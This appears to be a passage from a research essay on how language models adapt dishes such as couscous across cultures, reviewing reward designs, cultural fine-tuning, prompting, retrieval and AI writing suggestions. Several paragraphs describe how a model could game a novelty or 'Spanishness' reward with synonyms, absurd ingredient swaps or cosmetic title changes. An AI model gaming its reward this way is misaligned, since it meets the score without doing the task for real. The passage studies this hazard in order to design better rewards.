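If judges like these supplied the reward for a "creative Jamaican couscous", training would probably favour a dish that breaks with existing couscous over one that Jamaican cooks would find fitting. This is a guess, because the study doesn't compare cultures and none of its contextual standards concerns what a community already knows. A judge may also be right to ignore a prestigious brand name. The models rated "updates tradition" fairly high (5.54), so they don't treat tradition as irrelevant.

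A more direct test would be to ask a model separately how new a dish is to diners in Rabat and in Kingston, then compare its answers with those of people in both cities. A model that gave the same answer for both cities would be useless for rewarding cultural novelty.

### A reward for novelty and a reward for matching people

In the earlier example, a Moroccan couscous recipe has five equally common words (couscous, carrot, chickpeas, lamb and cumin). Human cooks replace one word for Spain and two for Jamaica, so their versions have Jensen–Shannon divergences (JSD) of 0.2 and 0.4 from the original.

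One possible reward is simply the divergence:

R₁ = JSD(P, Q)

where P is the Moroccan reference and Q is the model's recipe. Another compares it with h, the average divergence of human adaptations for the same pair of countries:

R₂ = −(JSD(P, Q) − h)²

R₂ is 0 when the model changes the dish exactly as much as people do, and negative otherwise.

| Words replaced | R₁, either country | R₂, Spain (h = 0.2) | R₂, Jamaica (h = 0.4) |
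|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| 1 | 0.2 | **0** | −0.04 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.04 | **0** |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.36 | −0.16 |
| 5 | **1.0** | −0.64 | −0.36 |

With R₁, the model does best by replacing every word, including "couscous", for both countries. If a rule forced it to keep "couscous", its novelty would stop at 0.8 for both. Either way, its novelty no longer depends on distance. With R₂, it does best by replacing one word for Spain and two for Jamaica, as the human cooks do.

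But R₂ is easy to game. Garbanzos are chickpeas, and some English-language recipes call cumin by its Hindi name, jeera. A model that wrote "couscous, carrot, garbanzos, lamb, jeera" would get a divergence of 0.4 and a perfect score for Jamaica without changing the dish.

Giving each ingredient a code would block this trick, but the model could then replace the lamb and cumin with oysters and liquorice. The divergence would again be 0.4 and the score perfect, because R₂ measures how much a recipe has changed, regardless of what it has changed into.

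A reward that compared the recipe with human Jamaican versions would catch the oysters. If it scored one recipe at a time, though, the model would earn most by writing the most typical Jamaican version every time, which is the loss of variety that preference tuning already tends to cause. To avoid that, the comparison has to be between all the recipes the model might write and all the recipes people write. Call the human distribution H and the model's π. Then

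KL(H ‖ π) = constant − E[ log π(y | x) ]

where the average is over human adaptations y of a dish and target country x. Making this divergence as small as possible is the same as making the human recipes as probable as possible, which is ordinary next-token training on human adaptations. So the version of the new reward that is hardest to game turns out to be the old objective with better data.

Getting the data would be difficult. GlobalFusion has only about 11 adaptations for each combination of dish and country, and a model trained on them would learn how food writers label dishes as well as how cooks adapt them.

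### Training on cultural data

Several groups have tried to make models more culturally aware by changing their training data, but none tested the result on recipes or stories.

Sahu and colleagues used their cultural labels in two ways. They first picked out the cultural items from an instruction dataset, about 475,000 of 3.1 million, and trained a finished model with 3.35 billion parameters on those items alone. Accuracy on NormAd, a test of social norms, rose by only 0.2 percentage points, while accuracy on a mathematics test fell by 5 points.

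They then trained the base model on the full dataset, with labels for details such as the kind of cultural content, the place and the subject. The labels came between the request and the answer, and half of the requests had none, so that the model would learn to supply them itself. Compared with training on the same data without labels, accuracy rose by 8 points on NormAd and by 6 on a test of social bias, but fell by 1 on BLEnD's questions about everyday life. The method kept the next-token objective and most of the text unchanged, which counts against premise 5. However, the labels also covered subject, task and language, so the gains may not come from the cultural ones. The same group surveyed 81 people and found that creative writing was among the tasks where users most wanted better cultural awareness, but none of the tests covered it.

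Fine-tuned models also did well in *AlignCultura* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026), which compared seven open models on 1,500 English questions about culture. The study counted answers with at least one cultural fault, such as a stereotype or vagueness that avoided the question. CulturePark, a model fine-tuned on cultural data, had such a fault in 36.4% of its answers, compared with 54.9% for Qwen3 8B, which had no special cultural training. The models also differ in other ways, so cultural training may not explain the whole gap. Just over half of the questions are about festivals, and only 100 are about food.

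The most relevant training experiment is *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), because it changed what training rewarded. It is part of pluralistic alignment, a field that aims to make models serve people whose values differ. The researchers took survey answers from 100 people in each of 20 countries and had language models turn them into about 500,000 training examples. Each example contains a realistic dilemma, an answer that fits the respondent's values and one that doesn't. The researchers then used preference tuning to make separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

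The researchers tested these versions on 900 dilemmas from a different framework, such as whether to give employees equal bonuses or reward the best performers. Tuning reduced the average error against each country's known scores by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the original model where the user came from reduced it by at most 6.3%. People in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the tuned model's answer more typical of their country about 66% of the time. The rate may be lower in everyday use, because the researchers showed them only the dilemmas where the two models' automatic scores differed most.

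Each of the five tuned models moved towards its own country, but they were still far too alike, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the real countries. Tuning on the preferred answers alone, without the rejected ones, raised this to 30%. If the same happened with recipes, a preference-tuned model could write more convincing Spanish and Jamaican versions of couscous, but the novelty of its recipes might not follow cultural distance much better than before.

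Rewarding variety wouldn't necessarily solve this. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), like related work, uses reinforcement learning to seek both quality and variety. But a model that wrote ten very different couscous recipes for Spain and the same ten for Jamaica would score high for variety and still show no relation between novelty and distance.

A mixture of rewards from different communities looks more promising. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) examines what happens when developers repeatedly train a model on the best of its own outputs. In tests on small images, selecting by a single reward damaged quality and variety the most, while a mixture of three rewards worked best. Each kind of variety survived mainly when the mixture included the reward that measured it. By analogy, Moroccan tastes would need their own reward, and a general reward for diversity might not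 protect them, but nobody has shown that this carries over from images to cooking.

### Prompts and retrieval

Other remedies leave training alone. In cultural prompting, a developer adds an instruction telling the model which country's culture to reflect. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested this on eight models with Hofstede's questionnaire. They added up how far each model's answers were from the real scores of China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. Cultural prompting reduced this total for seven models. For DeepSeek-V3.1 it fell from 1,037 points to 792, a drop of 24%. (The paper gives 31%, which is the drop as a share of the lower number.)

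Llama 3.1's survey answers moved away from the intended country in five of the six cases. When the prompt named France, all eight models' answers ended up closer to the United States than to France. The recipe study used similar prompts for creative output, and its models still didn't follow cultural distance as people do.

Retrieval is the only one of these remedies that researchers have tested directly on adapted recipes. Hu and colleagues took 500 recipes from seven Latin American countries and had models rewrite them for Spain, in Spanish, five times each. In plain retrieval, the model first receives five real Spanish recipes similar to the original. The researchers' own system, CARRIAGE, adds four steps:

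1. It rewrites the dish's title as a Spanish cook might put it, to find recipes that go by another name.
2. It ranks the recipes it finds by relevance, minus a penalty for resembling ones it has already chosen or written.
3. It shows the model a different retrieved recipe each time.
4. It lists the model's earlier versions and asks for something different.

The table shows how much the five versions differed in meaning, how Spanish a classifier rated them, and how close they stayed to the original. Higher is better in each column.

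| System | Variety | Fit to Spain | Closeness to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 0.232 | 0.451 | 0.404 |
| Llama with plain retrieval | 0.155 | 0.383 | 0.551 |
| Llama with CARRIAGE | 0.269 | 0.463 | 0.442 |
| Qwen2.5 7B alone | 0.247 | 0.404 | 0.439 |
| Qwen with CARRIAGE | 0.303 | 0.590 | 0.342 |
| Real Spanish recipes, unchanged | 0.462 | 0.512 | 0.301 |

Plain retrieval made Llama's recipes less varied and less Spanish. For more than three quarters of the dishes, the model's five versions were all closest to the same one or two retrieved recipes. CARRIAGE slightly improved all three scores for Llama. With Qwen, it made the recipes much more Spanish but moved them further from the original.

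The last two rows of the table suggest a problem with using such a score as a reward. The classifier scores recipes by Qwen with CARRIAGE as more Spanish than real Spanish recipes. This may be partly because the system had picked Spanish recipes that resemble Latin American ones. But the classifier uses only the title and the ingredients, so a model could also raise its score by adding "a la española" to the title and smoked paprika to the list. The scores agreed reasonably well with two Spanish speakers' ratings of 60 samples (0.59, against 0.68 between the two people), but nobody had trained a model to exploit the scores.

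CARRIAGE shows that a developer can improve cultural fit somewhat without a new objective. It doesn't show that retrieval restores the relation with distance, because the researchers report averages over all seven countries, not how much each country's dishes changed. No people rated the quality of the recipes. Across the whole collection, the recipes from every method, including retrieval without a language model, had a narrower range of ingredients than the original recipes.

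### What happens when people write with a model

All these remedies assume that models should adapt things more like people do. The best argument for this is the effect that models may otherwise have on human writing.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) describes an experiment in which 60 people in India and 58 in the United States wrote four short texts in English. Three were about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and the fourth asked their boss for two weeks' leave. About half wrote without help, while the rest saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed, which they could accept. The most common suggestions included pizza and sushi for the food question and Christmas for the festival.

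The model's suggestions made Indian participants write more like Americans. They changed both subjects and style, so that some participants described Indian food and festivals as a Westerner might. Indian participants relied on the suggestions more than Americans did, taking 53% of their text from the model compared with 42%. They also had to correct the suggestions more often, and each one they accepted saved them less time.

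The experiment covers one model and four short tasks, and doesn't show whether people's style changes permanently. Its Indian participants were mostly well-educated users of an English-language website, who may be more familiar with American culture than most Indians are. Still, it is stronger evidence of harm than the studies of model-written stories, because it compares people from the same country with and without a model. If many people make the same small changes, differences that no one intended to give up could gradually disappear.

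### Whether models should match the human pattern

People who worry about this harm have a good reason to want models to match human patterns. A model that kept the chickpeas in a Spanish couscous and changed more in a Jamaican one would at least preserve distinctions that cooks make. It would also be less likely to replace everything with onion, garlic and salt.

The opposite worry is that matching would freeze cultures as they were when the data was collected. French cooks made couscous, once a foreign dish, a familiar one, and a model rewarded for matching French recipes from before then would have worked against that change. If websites then filled with the model's recipes, the next collection of "human" references would include them too. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people might similarly adopt a model's standards for judging creativity and pass them on through future training data.

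Matching could also turn a national average into a stereotype. PLURAL points out that a model that defaults to the centre of a country's opinions risks stereotyping its users, while one that ignores national tendencies risks flattening real differences. Faithful matching can raise moral problems too. If a survey respondent in PLURAL's data said that men should have more right to a job than women, the training examples defend that view. Recipes rarely raise such problems, but a model that matches national tastes may still keep offering jerk seasoning to a Jamaican cook who dislikes it.

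Much of this disagreement depends on whether the model matches the average human recipe or the whole distribution. Human recipes for the same pair of countries vary widely, and cultural distance explains only a few percent of the variation in their novelty. A model that reproduced the whole distribution would sometimes write a Jamaican couscous without jerk seasoning, and sometimes one that hardly differed from the Moroccan dish. Its recipes would be much less stereotyped than the average recipe repeated. The model would still become outdated eventually, so developers would have to keep collecting new recipes.

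A third view is that the user should decide how much a recipe changes. Someone cooking for a Moroccan grandmother and someone planning a restaurant menu may want very different amounts, and neither has to care what the average cook does. *Coherence Maximization* calls a model steerable if, when told to represent a particular group, it gives answers consistent with that group. For recipes, users would also need to control how far the model departs from the original. In the toy example, a developer could replace h in R₂ with an amount the user asks for.

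Letting users choose how much to change a dish seems the most sensible goal for a chatbot, but current models may not be able to do this yet. In the recipe study, asking for a "traditional" version instead of a "surprising" one made little consistent difference. Models would first have to learn to change a dish by different amounts, and human adaptations are a natural source of examples for teaching them.

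Letting users choose also works poorly for tools that complete sentences as people type, because most of these tools give users no place to say what they want. The participants who saw suggestions accepted only 12% of them, yet the Indian writers' essays still became more American. GPT-4o did offer Indian suggestions once the preceding text gave an Indian context, but the writer first had to start the sentence without help.
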